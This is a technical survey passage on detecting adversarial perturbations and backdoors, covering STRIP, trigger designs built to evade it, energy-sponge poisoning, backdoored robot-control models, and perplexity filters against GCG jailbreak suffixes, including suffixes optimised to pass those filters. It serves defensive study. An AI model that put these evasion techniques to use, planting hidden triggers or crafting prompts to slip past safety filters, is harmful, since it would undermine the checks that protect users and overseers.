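At test time, a universal perturbation aimed at one class does the same thing as a fixed backdoor trigger. The attacker adds a pattern to an image, and the model outputs the class the attacker wants. The two differ only in why the model responds to the pattern. Somebody trained the model to respond to the backdoor trigger, whereas the universal perturbation exploits a weakness the model already had.

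Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, call such weaknesses natural backdoors. They searched 56 normally trained models from the internet and found 315 natural backdoors, at least one in every model. In an unaltered ImageNet classifier, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture caused 93.82% of the 50,000 validation images to be classified as the target class. The planted trigger they used for comparison covered 4.6%. Text models also have natural backdoors. Adding the word "tomatoes" changed one classifier's output on 90% of test film reviews.

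Tao and colleagues point out that natural backdoors resemble universal perturbations, but they define natural backdoors more broadly. A trigger may change the image a lot, as long as people still recognise what it shows. This allows triggers such as a bright patch, which a small limit on pixel changes would rule out, so a model that resists small perturbations can still have natural backdoors.

This makes it hard to prove that someone tampered with a model. If a defender finds a small pattern that sends most images to one class, it could be a planted trigger or a natural one. All 56 normally trained models had natural triggers, so finding one is weak evidence of an attack. A search may also miss natural triggers, since scanners built for planted backdoors found at most 65 of the 315.

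Planted and natural backdoors also need different remedies. Retraining from scratch on trusted data removes a planted backdoor but may well recreate a natural one, since Tao and colleagues trace natural backdoors mainly to the composition of the dataset. They removed the natural backdoors they studied with extra training designed for that purpose, which lowered accuracy by less than 2%.

Attacks that wait for a trigger also blur this distinction, because patterns the attacker never used in training can activate a planted backdoor. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can happen even after a defence has stopped the original trigger from working.

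### Small shifts everywhere and large shifts now and then

An attack that changes a few scores drastically can be harder to detect than one that changes every score slightly. Suppose clean scores follow a normal distribution and the detector flags the highest 5% of them. One attack raises every score by 0.3 standard deviations, while another raises only one score in 1,000, by 3 standard deviations.

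| Attack | Attacked inputs flagged | Shift in the average score | Inputs needed for 3 standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 standard deviations, every input | 9% | 0.3 | 100 |
| 3 standard deviations, one input in 1,000 | 91% | 0.003 | 1,000,000 |

The last column comes from the standard error, which measures how much an average varies by chance. For *n* inputs it is the standard deviation divided by √n. If an attack affects a share *q* of inputs and shifts each of those by *d* standard deviations, the average stands three standard errors out when

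n = ( 3 / (q · d) )²

A single input gives little evidence of the widespread attack, because testing it catches the attack only slightly more often than the 5% that random flagging would catch. But the average score of 100 inputs has a standard error of 0.1 standard deviations, so a shift of 0.3 standard deviations is three standard errors. Flagging the average at a 5% false positive rate would catch the attack 91% of the time, the same rate at which the single-input test catches the rare attack.

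Pooling helps much less against the rare attack, because each attacked score is averaged with 999 clean ones. By the time the average has clearly shifted, the attacker has used the trigger about 1,000 times. The single-input test would have flagged about 912 of those triggered inputs, along with about 50,000 clean ones.

Averaging the scores is also a poor way to detect rare attacks, and counting extreme scores works better. Only 0.135% of clean inputs score more than 3 standard deviations above the mean, but half of the triggered inputs do. Among 49,000 inputs, the defender would expect about 66 such scores without an attack and about 90 with one, a difference of three standard errors. This is still a lot of data, but it is a twentieth of what the average needs.

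### Why the widespread attack needs a trusted baseline

The 100-input test works only if the defender knows what the average score should be. If an attacker has poisoned the model so that every score is higher, the scores in the defender's calibration set are higher too, and so is the threshold. The detector still flags 5% of inputs as usual, so the defender sees no sign of the attack.

If an attacker adds a universal perturbation to every image from a camera, the defender can use clean images collected earlier as a baseline. If the model itself is poisoned, no input can serve as a baseline, and the defender has to compare the model with another one they trust. Even that comparison may be inconclusive, because two classifiers trained without poisoning can make the same predictions with different energies. A shift of 0.3 standard deviations might be ordinary variation between training runs,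 and the defender would have to train several models to find out.

When an attack waits for a rare trigger, nearly all the inputs the model receives are untouched, so their scores show what is normal for the model.

The baseline has its own sampling error. With 100 reference inputs and 100 new ones, the shift of 0.3 standard deviations is only 2.1 standard errors. Collecting more data reduces this error, but it also makes harmless changes in the average easier to detect. If new lighting raises scores by 0.1 standard deviations, that is one standard error after 100 inputs and ten after 10,000. A test sensitive enough to detect a shift of 0.003 would also flag almost any harmless change.

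### Pooling on real attacks

The experiments in *USAD* show how quickly attacked inputs become hard to detect when they are mixed with clean ones. The detector compares the classifier's internal features for a batch of new images with those for a trusted clean set. To set the threshold, it pools the two sets, splits the pool in half at random many times, and measures the difference between the halves each time. It flags the batch if the difference between the batch and the clean set is larger than 95% of these random differences, so it flags at most about 5% of clean batches.

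The table shows how often three versions of the test flagged a batch under an ordinary PGD attack on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 4/255. SAMMD, an earlier method, compares the average features of the two sets. Variance discrepancy compares how spread out the features are. USAD combines variance discrepancy with a measure of how the features respond to random noise.

| Batch | SAMMD | Variance discrepancy | USAD |
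|---|---|---|---|
| 10 attacked images | 29% | 100% | 100% |
| 50 attacked images | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 attacked and 40 clean images | 5% | 78% | 35% |
| 50 clean images | 4% | 6% | 4% |

SAMMD had a modest chance of raising an alarm when it tested ten attacked images alone. When the batch also included 40 clean images, it did no better than its false alarm rate. Measuring the spread worked much better on the mixed batch, and also outperformed the combined test. An attacker who controls how many attacked inputs arrive together can therefore do a lot to avoid detection without changing the inputs themselves.

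Pooling requires only that the attacks push some measurable feature of the batch in the same direction, so it can work even when each image gets a different perturbation, as in PGD.

Larger batches also help against a detector-aware attacker. When PGD was optimised both to fool the classifier and to reduce the variance discrepancy, the variance discrepancy test flagged 19% of batches of ten and 61% of batches of fifty. Under an attack on its own combined statistic, USAD flagged 82% of batches of ten and 99.8% of batches of twenty. Every image in these batches was attacked, which is the best case for the defender.

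### Attacks on electricity use

The closest thing to a direct comparison of the two kinds of attack comes from research on power consumption. "Energy" in that research means electrical energy and is unrelated to the energy score that Liu and colleagues compute from logits.

Some chips save electricity by skipping multiplications by zero. Networks that use ReLU produce many zeros. Cinà, Demontis and colleagues (2022), in *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning*, showed that whoever trains the network can take most of that saving away. In their attack, some of the training steps minimise

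loss − λ · (number of neurons with a non-zero output)

The first term keeps the classifier accurate, while the second rewards it for activating more neurons. Since a count of active neurons has no useful slope, the attacker replaces it with a smooth approximation, the sum of *a*²/(*a*² + σ) over the neurons, where *a* is a neuron's output. When σ is small, a neuron adds 0 to the sum if its output is 0 and close to 1 for nearly any other output. The attacker doesn't change the training images or their labels.

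The usual measure is the energy ratio, which divides the energy the chip uses when it skips zeros by the energy it would use without skipping. At 100%, skipping saves nothing. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, Cinà and colleagues raised the ratio from 74.9% to 84.7%, while accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points. With a higher λ, the ratio reached 92.2% and accuracy fell by 1.4 points. On a larger network trained on celebrity faces, the ratio rose from 62.7% to 98.4%, and accuracy also rose.

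This poisoning affects every input, whereas *Energy Backdoor Attack to Deep Neural Networks* (Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that depends on a trigger. The training objective rewards active neurons on triggered images and penalises them on clean ones. Training first treats triggered images as an extra class, so that the network learns to distinguish them from clean images, then removes that class and restores the correct labels. On CIFAR-10, the finished classifier's accuracy was 94.36% on clean images and 92.64% on triggered ones, compared with 94.49% for an unaltered network.

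The same group tested both attacks side by side in a survey, Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues (2025), in *Energy-Latency Attacks*. The table gives the average energy ratios:

| Network and data | Unaltered | Indiscriminate poisoning, clean images | Backdoor, clean images | Backdoor, triggered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 86.59% | 87.13% | 86.29% | 87.30% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 86.80% | 87.54% | 87.81% | 89.00% |
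| MobileNet-V2, CIFAR-10 | 81.42% | 82.21% | 81.99% | 83.13% |
| MobileNet-V2, Tiny ImageNet | 80.73% | 82.64% | 82.31% | 83.23% |

The two attacks differed as expected for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Indiscriminate poisoning raised average energy consumption on clean images from 50.57 to 50.88 millijoules. The backdoored network used slightly less energy than the unaltered one on clean images and more on triggered images. Its ratio on clean images was near the unaltered network's 86.59%, at 86.13% in the text of the backdoor paper and 86.29% in that paper's table and the survey.

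In the other three rows, the backdoor also raised energy consumption on clean images. For ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset with more classes, the increase was larger than with indiscriminate poisoning. That model's accuracy on clean images also fell from 72.90% to 68.02%, which a customer might notice before the extra energy use. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues suggest that the networks were too small to meet the conflicting goals on such a hard task. A trigger-conditioned attack is stealthy on clean inputs only if training confines the effect to inputs with the trigger.

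Brachemi Meftah and colleagues write that indiscriminate poisoning raises consumption on any input, "thereby compromising its stealthiness". That is true for a defender with a trusted baseline. The unaltered ResNet-18's ratio ranged from 84.96% to 88.30% over the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. If the ratios are normally distributed, that range implies a standard deviation of about 0.43 points. The poisoned network's 0.54-point increase is then about 1.2 standard deviations, and averaging over six images would be enough to put it three standard errors above the baseline.

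A customer who outsourced the training usually has no such baseline. Cinà and colleagues point out that the normal ratio depends so much on the network and the data that it is hard to know without training the model oneself. Published figures don't help much either. Cinà and colleagues reported a ratio of 74.9% for an unaltered ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and the 2025 papers reported 86.59% for theirs, a gap more than twenty times the increase the customer would be looking for. If the customer sets a limit on consumption instead, the attacker can choose λ to stay just below it.

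### Detecting universal perturbations

The property that makes a universal attack cheap also gives the defender a test for it, since a pattern that works on every image should work on the defender's images too. Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino (2018), in *SentiNet*, use this to detect planted triggers and adversarial patches with the same method, whether or not anyone altered the model. SentiNet works as follows:

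1. Find the region of the image that most influenced the prediction.
2. Paste that region onto many clean images and count how many of them the model now assigns to the suspect class.
3. Repeat the pasting with the region's content replaced by noise, and record the model's confidence.
4. Flag the input if the two results together are unusual compared with those for clean images.

SentiNet uses the noise for comparison because a large region can cause errors just by covering the object. A malicious patch changes many predictions, while noise of the same shape leaves the model fairly confident. On average, SentiNet detected 96.22% of attacks and passed 95.36% of clean inputs. Chou and colleagues also attacked it with full knowledge of how it works. To hide a patch from the first step, they had to weaken its influence so much that it stopped working on most images.

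SentiNet needs a pattern it can cut out, so it suits patches and stickers. A later patch detector, *SpaNN* (2025), did well on a universal patch for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 after training on a different patch. Neither method is designed for a faint perturbation spread over the whole image.

*Defense against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2017), the first defence dedicated to attacks that add the same change to every image, trains a network to clean the image and a separate detector to examine what the cleaning removed. Pooling many images could also help detect these attacks. On CIFAR-10, each pixel value has a standard deviation of roughly 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. If every image carries the same change of 8/255, a pixel's average over about 570 images shifts three standard errors from its clean value. A test that used all 3,072 values at once would need fewer images. PGD's perturbations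 differ from image to image, so they would partly cancel in the average.

*Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Sun, Sun and Zhao, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on entropy. It measures entropy inside the network instead of at its output, by applying softmax to the outputs of each layer's neurons and computing the entropy of the result. For four neurons, the entropy is 2 bits when their outputs are equal, but 0.38 bits when the outputs are 5, 1, 1 and 1, because one neuron dominates.

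They computed these entropies for the same images with and without a universal perturbation aimed at a chosen class. In the early layers of a ResNet-50, the two groups had similar entropies. In the middle layers, some perturbed images had lower entropy, but the groups overlapped. In the deepest layers, the two groups separated clearly. Averaged over all the networks and target classes, the difference was 16.7%.

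Sun and colleagues also gave the networks the perturbation by itself. Its entropy in the deep layers was very low, and the entropy of the perturbed photographs followed it closely. They conclude that the perturbation influences the prediction far more than the photograph does. If so, the prediction might also stay the same when the perturbed photograph is blended with clean images, which is how STRIP exposes triggers.

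Sun and colleagues use the finding to repair the network, though a threshold on deep-layer entropy would also be an obvious detector. Their method alters clean images to lower their deep-layer entropy, then trains the network to label them correctly. It needs at most 5% of the training data and no knowledge of the attacker's target class. Across seven networks, the attack success rate fell from 79.4% to 2.8%, and accuracy on clean images fell by about two percentage points. TRADES, an adversarial training method that compares predictions on clean and attacked images, reduced the success rate to 2.2% but lowered accuracy by 11 points.

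The main tests seem to reuse perturbations computed for the original network. An attacker who has the repaired network could compute new ones, which would be a harder test. The results are encouraging but incomplete evidence about detection. Sun and colleagues report no detection rate, and the 16.7% difference between averages isn't enough to work out how many perturbed images a threshold would catch, because that also depends on the spread around those averages.

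Nobody seems to have published a test of the energy score on universal perturbations. All ten attacks in Gursoy and Mansard's comparison compute a new change for each image. The entropy results don't show how well the energy score would work, because adding the same amount to every output changes the energy but not the entropy.

One indirect reason to expect low energies is that universal patches tend to produce very large values in a network's deep features, according to earlier work that Sun and colleagues cite. The last layer multiplies those features by its weights, so larger features usually mean larger logits and a lower energy. A detector that flags low energies might therefore catch such patches. But when Sun and colleagues tested two defences that limit feature size, the attacks still succeeded 55.9% and 62.3% of the time. Large features evidently aren't essential to these attacks,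 so an attacker who knew about an energy detector could probably avoid them.

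## How a trigger's dependence on the input affects detection

A fixed trigger that overrides everything else in an image gives the attacker the same result almost every time. STRIP detects this reliability by blending an input with many clean images and flagging the input if the model's predictions stay certain. An attacker can avoid the test by making the backdoor's effect depend more on the input. Designs vary a lot in whether this has drawbacks for the attacker and whether it also hides the backdoor from other tests.

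### Why a reliable trigger is easy to see

*Scalable Backdoor Detection in Neural Networks* (2020) gives a formula for the link between reliability and entropy. Suppose someone adds a trigger to many images from C classes, and the model assigns at least a share 1 − δ of them to the attacker's class. The entropy of the predicted classes is then limited:

H ≤ −(1 − δ) · log₂(1 − δ) − δ · log₂( δ / (C − 1) )

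The limit is reached when the failures spread evenly over the other classes. With ten classes it works out as follows:

| Trigger's success rate | Highest possible entropy |
|---|---|
| 99% | 0.11 bits |
| 90% | 0.79 bits |
| 70% | 1.83 bits |
| 50% | 2.58 bits |
| 10% | 3.32 bits |

When ten predictions are equally common, each occurs 10% of the time and their entropy is 3.32 bits. A trigger that works 10% of the time therefore need not lower the entropy, while one that works 99% of the time must.

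The formula describes one trigger on many images, whereas STRIP blends other images into one suspect image. Whether STRIP detects the trigger depends on how often the trigger still works after blending. This rate can be much lower than the success rate on the attacker's own images, so an attacker can evade STRIP while keeping a high success rate.

Even a fixed trigger may stop working after blending if it is faint. *Detecting Backdoor in Deep Neural Networks via Intentional Adversarial Perturbations* (2021) reports that STRIP caught 96.32% of triggered images on CIFAR-10, 73.95% on traffic signs and 63.40% on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images. Some of the images STRIP missed had faint triggers.

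Entropy also reveals a backdoor only while the backdoor is active. *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021) describes one that stays dormant until the user compresses the model by storing its weights less precisely. Before compression, triggered and clean inputs had similarly high entropies, so a customer who tested only the delivered model would have missed the backdoor. After compression, the entropy of the triggered inputs dropped, which is the signal STRIP uses.

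### A new trigger for each input

*Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) introduced SSBA, which gives every image its own faint pattern. A neural network hides the same short text in each image, and the resulting pixel changes depend on the image.

With 10% of the training images poisoned, SSBA worked on 99.5% of test images from 200 ImageNet classes and 100% of face photographs, compared with 99.7% and 100% for a fixed patch. Accuracy on clean images fell by less than one percentage point. Under STRIP, SSBA's images had higher entropy than those of two attacks with fixed triggers.

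"Sample-specific" has two definitions. Li and colleagues require only that the pattern differs from image to image. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *The "Beatrix" Resurrections*, also require that a trigger made for one image has no effect on another. When Li and colleagues swapped triggers between images, the attack still worked on 23.3% of the ImageNet pictures and 98.1% of the faces. The attack on faces clearly meets only the first definition.

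They suggest that triggers transfer between faces because faces are so alike, but another of their results points to a simpler explanation. When they generated triggers for images of random noise, the backdoor activated at least 99.9% of the time. The model seems to have learned to recognise the hidden text, or traces of the network that hides it, whatever the picture shows. In that case, the pattern depends on the input, but the model's rule for recognising it is nearly as general as a rule for recognising a sticker. SSBA would then evade STRIP mostly because blending obscures a faint pattern.

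In *Marksman Backdoor*, Doan, Lao and Li (2022) go further and train a generator that makes a trigger for any image and any class the attacker names. The attack's success rate reached 100% in several experiments, and triggered and clean inputs had similar entropies under STRIP. However, the attacker has to control the training, while SSBA only requires some poisoned images in the training set.

STRIP also misses some triggers that are large and visible. The triggers in *FaceHack* (2020) are changes to a whole face, such as an open mouth or a photo filter. At a false positive rate of 1%, STRIP caught 30% of the images with a slightly open mouth, its best result, and none of those with a filter. STRIP blends a second photograph into the input, which disrupts an expression or a filter far more than it disrupts a small opaque sticker.

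### Triggers that work only on chosen inputs

An ordinary backdoor trigger makes a malware classifier accept any malicious program that carries it. Malware authors have little reason to protect other people's malware, so *Jigsaw Puzzle* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) proposes a trigger meant to work only in combination with features that programs in the attacker's own malware family already share.

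They tested ten families from a collection of nearly 150,000 Android apps, and ran STRIP on three of them:

| Trigger | Success on own malware | Success on other malware | STRIP's AUROC | Caught at a 15% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.98% | 99.98% | 80.1% | 66.5% |
| Selective, Mobisec family | 97.9% | 23.4% | 48.6% | 11.7% |
| Selective, Leadbolt family | 92.7% | 8.7% | 39.6% | 10.0% |
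| Selective, Tencentprotect family | 95.4% | 50.0% | 47.2% | 10.1% |

Making the trigger selective lowered the success rate by two to seven percentage points for these three families. Across all ten families, the success rate on the attacker's own malware ranged from 74.2% to 97.9%. The trigger was far from perfectly selective, since for one family it also protected 66.3% of other people's malware.

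STRIP performed poorly here even on ordinary triggers. At a false positive rate of 3%, it caught only 3% of them, which is what random flagging would achieve. Yang and colleagues think the cause is the data. The input to their classifier is a long list of ones and zeros for each program, mostly zeros, and adding two such lists can produce a combination unlike any real program.

A bigger problem with the comparison is that the overall AUROC is a poor guide to how much of the attacker's own malware STRIP catches, which is what a defender would want to know. Each test used 2,000 triggered samples, both malicious and benign, but the three families contain only 48, 210 and 142 programs. Unless the test reused programs, about 90% or more of the triggered samples came from outside the attacker's family, where the trigger is supposed to do nothing. An AUROC near 50% is therefore unsurprising, because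 there was often no effect to detect.

### Triggers that must be nearly exact

An attack can also use the same trigger for every input but train the model to respond only when the trigger is complete. *BELT* (Qiu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) adds incomplete copies of the trigger to some training images and leaves those images correctly labelled, so the model learns to ignore incomplete triggers. When STRIP blends another picture into the image, it damages the trigger, and the model no longer responds to it.

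A trigger's exclusivity describes how little it can be distorted before it stops working, and is measured by searching for the largest distortion at which it still works. At 0% the trigger works however distorted it is, and at 100% only the original works. For an ordinary patch on CIFAR-10, making the backdoor stricter raised exclusivity from 0% to 84.55%. The attack's success rate fell only from 100% to 99.98%, and accuracy on clean images rose slightly. Across four kinds of trigger and three datasets, the success rate stayed above 97%. STRIP's entropy scores had separated images with the ordinary patch from clean ones, but with the stricter backdoor the scores overlapped heavily.

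These figures come from digital images with perfect copies of the trigger. In the physical world, where something may cover part of a sticker, a strict backdoor should fail more often. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that too much exclusivity makes a trigger fragile.

However, the trigger does not have to match exactly to work. Adding random noise to the images harmed the classifier more than the backdoor. Accuracy on clean inputs fell from 94.85% to 69.79%, while the trigger still worked 90.54% of the time. The model had learned to ignore triggers with missing pieces, which it had seen in training, but it usually responded to noisy ones. A detector might therefore still find the trigger by altering the image in a way the attacker hadn't prepared for.

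### Backdoors that usually fail

The most direct way to weaken the signal is to make the backdoor work less often. In *Low-ASR Backdoors*, Riaz and Yu (2026) took models with ordinary backdoors and trained them further on triggered images with correct labels. This lowered the backdoor's success rate and left accuracy on clean images about the same.

Triggered images had clearly lower entropies than clean ones with the original backdoors, but the entropies overlapped once the backdoors were weakened. Three other detectors also missed the weakened backdoors. One of them, FreeEagle, examines how a model's internal features favour particular classes, and its anomaly score on CIFAR-10 fell from 2.511 to 0.219, below the threshold of 1. DeBackdoor searches for a working trigger, and the best one it found for CIFAR-10 had an estimated success rate of 91% on the original backdoored model, 16% on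 the weakened one and 11% on a clean one.

Riaz and Yu argue that an attack that usually fails can still be useful, because the attacker keeps a copy of the model and can try inputs on it in private, then submit only one that works. At a success rate of 10%, finding one takes ten tries on average. This takes some effort beforehand, but the deployed system may never receive a failed attempt.

This argument also implies that a detector should be tested on the inputs an attacker would actually submit, which are those where the trigger works. Suppose the trigger works on 10% of images, and STRIP flags all of those but only 5% of the rest. STRIP then flags 14.5% of triggered images overall, which looks close to useless at a false positive rate of 5%, even though it catches every attack that would succeed. Riaz and Yu compare the entropies of triggered images as a group, so their comparison doesn't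 show how well STRIP would detect the ones an attacker would submit. STRIP might well miss many of those too, because Riaz and Yu also found that weakened triggers quickly stop working as the perturbation grows.

The weakened models were still biased towards the attacker's class. Riaz and Yu took triggered images on which the backdoor had failed and changed their pixels step by step, as in a targeted gradient attack. The models switched to the attacker's class after about two steps, compared with about 30 for clean images on a clean model. This comparison changes both the model and the images, so it would be worth repeating with clean images on the weakened model. Still, the large gap suggests that distance to the target class could reveal a backdoor that entropy misses. Using this distance as a detector would be harder because the defender doesn't have the trigger.

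### Robots that misbehave only slightly

The most recent evidence comes from models that control robots. These models take camera images, the robot's joint positions and a written instruction, and output the next movements. *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (Syeda and Elmahallawy, November 2026) compared several backdoors in one such model on two tasks, sorting cubes and moving a toy brick.

State Backdoor, an earlier attack, causes a large failure whenever the joint positions contain its trigger. The new "self-suppressing" attack also needs a code word in the instruction, and a different code word switches it off. The "cross-modal" attack needs one trigger in the joint positions and another in the image.

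| Attack | Task | Success rate | Distance from the normal action | Flagged as outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State Backdoor | Sorting | 86% | 19.04 | 98% |
| State Backdoor | Moving | 74% | 13.56 | 96% |
| Self-suppressing | Sorting | 67% | 1.42 | 1% |
| Self-suppressing | Moving | 66% | 1.30 | 9% |
| Cross-modal | Sorting | 79% | 1.01 | 11% |
| Cross-modal | Moving | 43% | 9.83 | 76% |

The outlier score here comes from an isolation forest, not from logits, energy or entropy. An isolation forest splits the data at random and treats points that are easy to separate from the others as outliers. Its only input here is the six numbers that describe the robot's next movement. Syeda and Elmahallawy set it to flag about 10% of normal actions, and it flags the self-suppressing backdoor's actions less often than that.

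Syeda and Elmahallawy's results fit a simpler explanation for this stealth than the extra conditions they credit: how far an attack moves the actions from normal predicts detection much better than the number of conditions does. Across seven attacks on two tasks, the detector flagged at least 76% of actions whenever the average action was more than 9 units from normal, and at most 18% whenever it was less than 2.5 units away. The cross-modal attack needs two triggers on both tasks, yet the detector flagged 11% of its actions on one and 76% on the other.

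Another test did flag the self-suppressing backdoor on both tasks. It compares the distribution of actions over 100 triggered inputs with that over 100 clean ones, and the divergence was over 100 times the threshold. Each action looked ordinary on its own, but as a group the actions were distributed differently from those on clean inputs. A defender would struggle to use this test because it requires a batch of inputs known to carry the trigger.

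STRIP, adapted to measure how much the actions vary, missed the self-suppressing backdoor. It also missed State Backdoor on both tasks, although that attack has no extra conditions.

Syeda and Elmahallawy repeated the attacks on a larger robot model, where detection rates for the self-suppressing backdoor were about 10%. They attribute the near-zero change in the model's actions to suppressed behaviour, so these detection rates may have been measured while the backdoor was inactive.

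### Does more dependence mean more stealth?

A trigger doesn't have to vary with the input to be stealthy, since Qiu and colleagues got a fixed patch past STRIP. By their measure, the patch trained with near misses was also far more exclusive than triggers generated for each image. On CIFAR-10, its exclusivity was 85%, compared with 22% for SSBA and 6% for another generated trigger. The measure depends partly on the size and type of trigger, so the exact ranking means little, but a pattern made for one image is evidently not always the only one that works on that image.

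The rule holds better for detectors that rely on the trigger behaving consistently, such as STRIP and trigger inversion, which searches for a small pattern that makes the model assign many images to one class. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on backdoors, inversion performed acceptably in more than half of the programme's test rounds, but it assumes a small and consistent trigger.

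Changing the model instead of the image can recover the signal. Hou, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *IBD-PSC*, do this with batch normalisation layers, which standardise a network's internal values and then rescale them:

output = γ · (input − mean) / standard deviation + β

The detector multiplies the learned parameters γ and β by 1.5, first in the last layers and then in progressively more of the earlier ones. It averages the altered models' confidence in the class the original model predicted, and flags the input if the average is high.

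On CIFAR-10, confidence fell steadily for clean images but hardly changed for triggered ones, whether the attack used a fixed patch, a physical trigger or WaNet, the image-warping backdoor that STRIP largely fails to detect. In a model without a backdoor, confidence fell at nearly the same rate for both kinds of image. Hou and colleagues prove, under certain assumptions, that enough amplification makes a backdoored model assign even clean images to the attacker's class. Clean images therefore lose their original prediction, while triggered images keep theirs because it was already the attacker's class.

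Blending an input with another image damages a fragile trigger before the network processes it, whereas changing the network's weights leaves the trigger intact. Softmax confidence after a weight change can therefore expose a trigger that entropy after blending misses. Measuring confidence this way requires access to the weights and a few clean images.

Detectors can also use a model's internal features. Ma and colleagues measure how strongly pairs of features vary together and compare the result with what is normal for the predicted class. An image of a dog with a trigger may be labeled "cat", but its features don't vary together the way a cat's do. Against triggers generated for each input, the method reached an F1 score of 91.1%, compared with 36.9% for the best earlier detector.

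*Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) applies an outlier test to a model's hidden states rather than its outputs. The test caught 92.4% of manipulated inputs on an image retrieval task, with a false positive rate of 9.93%, and all 500 triggered prompts on a second task, with a false positive rate of 2.6%. The trigger on the second task was an ordinary word, "image" or "images", so these results are weak evidence about triggers that vary with the input. They do suggest that the robot study might have caught more by testing the model's hidden states instead of the robot's movements.

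A defender can also examine the model instead of screening its inputs. One such detector is a classifier trained on thousands of clean and backdoored models. The near-miss training of Qiu and colleagues lowered its AUROC from 95.6% to between 76% and 78%, still well above chance. The selective malware backdoors lowered it further, from 96.0% to between 52% and 55%. This kind of detector sends test inputs to the model and analyzes the outputs, so a backdoor that reacts to fewer inputs gives it less to find.

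Reading the weights directly avoids that limitation. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (November 2026) compares the changes that fine-tuning made to a model with those in clean models. Its scores were identical at every level of camouflage because the strongest trace was in layers 6 to 8, which the camouflage did not alter. An attacker who knew this would presumably try to disguise those layers too. The first version of the test also flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. After the researchers rescaled the weight changes to a common size, the test flagged none of the six and still caught every backdoored model in that run.

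None of these comparisons includes the energy score. The attacks defeat STRIP because their triggers stop working when the image is blended with others, but the energy score is computed on the unblended image. A strict patch may therefore change the energy about as much as an ordinary patch.

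## Likelihood and energy scores for language model prompts

A language model assigns a probability to every text, so a defender can check how unusual a prompt is before the model answers it. The usual score is perplexity, which is low for fluent text and high for nonsense. In 2023 it caught nearly all the machine-generated strings that attackers were using to get forbidden answers, but it is much less effective against attacks written in ordinary sentences.

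### From token probabilities to perplexity

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the tokens before it. Minus the logarithm of that product is the negative log-likelihood. It grows with the length of the text, so perplexity takes the average per token and then undoes the logarithm:

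perplexity = exp( −(1/n) · Σ log p(token i | earlier tokens) )

Suppose the four tokens of a short prompt have probabilities of 0.2, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. Their product is 0.004, so the negative log-likelihood is 5.52, the average per token is 1.38 and the perplexity is 3.98. A text in which every token had a probability of about one in four would have the same perplexity. If the last token is instead a stray symbol with a probability of 0.0001, the perplexity rises to 31.6.

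Averaging over a long prompt can hide an unusual suffix. If 40 ordinary tokens have an average negative log-likelihood of 3 and a 20-token suffix averages 9, the whole prompt averages 5, a perplexity of 148. With 400 ordinary tokens before the same suffix, the perplexity is only 27, compared with 20 without the suffix. Windowed perplexity avoids this by scoring short stretches separately and keeping the highest score. A window containing only the suffix would score about 8,100.

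### How perplexity differs from the energy score

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts the input text, while the energy score is computed from a classifier's logits. A film review can therefore have ordinary perplexity and still produce unusual logits in the classifier.

Unlike the energy score, perplexity also doesn't depend on the overall level of the logits. At each position, a language model is a classifier over the tokens in its vocabulary, and the negative log-likelihood of the actual next token is its cross-entropy loss. Perplexity is calculated from this loss, so like softmax confidence, it stays the same if a constant is added to every logit.

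Perplexity is easier to justify as a measure of density than an image classifier's energy. A language model's probabilities for all possible texts of a given length add up to 1, so the normalising constant is known. Training a language model also directly minimises negative log-likelihood, whereas training an image classifier does not constrain its energy.

A likelihood reflects only how common a text is. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) compares the perplexity of three sentences under GPT-2, an early open language model. "This film is good" has a perplexity of 137. Changing "good" to "bad" reverses the meaning and raises the perplexity to 237, but misspelling "good" with an extra letter raises it to 1,045 even though the meaning stays the same.

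### Filters against nonsensical suffixes

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it was trained to refuse. In 2023, Zou and colleagues published Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an automatic method that adds a suffix to the request and keeps swapping its tokens, guided by the gradient of a loss, until the model complies. The objective doesn't reward readable text, so the suffixes are usually gibberish.

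In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) generated about 1,400 such prompts and scored them with GPT-2. Nearly 90% had a perplexity above 1,000. Some ordinary prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks, especially short phrases and prompts with code, mathematics, misspellings or languages other than English. The best single threshold was 997, which would flag the misspelled film review.

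Many of the ordinary prompts with very high scores were shorter than prompts with a suffix, so Alon and Kamfonas trained a small classifier on perplexity and length together. It caught 355 of 359 machine-made attacks in the test set, but none of the 23 jailbreaks written by people.

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, set the threshold at the highest perplexity among a set of harmful requests without suffixes. The filter therefore passes all of those requests and detects only the suffix. Across five models, it caught at least 99% of GCG prompts. It also flagged an average of 6.3% of ordinary prompts, or 8.9% when it used windows of ten tokens. They considered these rates too high for rejecting prompts outright, but thought the filter might be useful for choosing which prompts to treat with other defences.

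They also attacked their own filter by adding perplexity to GCG's objective. With a small weight on perplexity, 20-token suffixes almost always passed the plain filter, but only about a fifth passed the windowed one, and the jailbreak worked much less often. Ten-token suffixes did better. The jailbreak worked for 52% of them and 32% passed the windowed filter, so at most 32% did both. Text was harder to optimise than images because an attacker has to swap whole tokens and can't make small changes to them, as PGD does to pixels.

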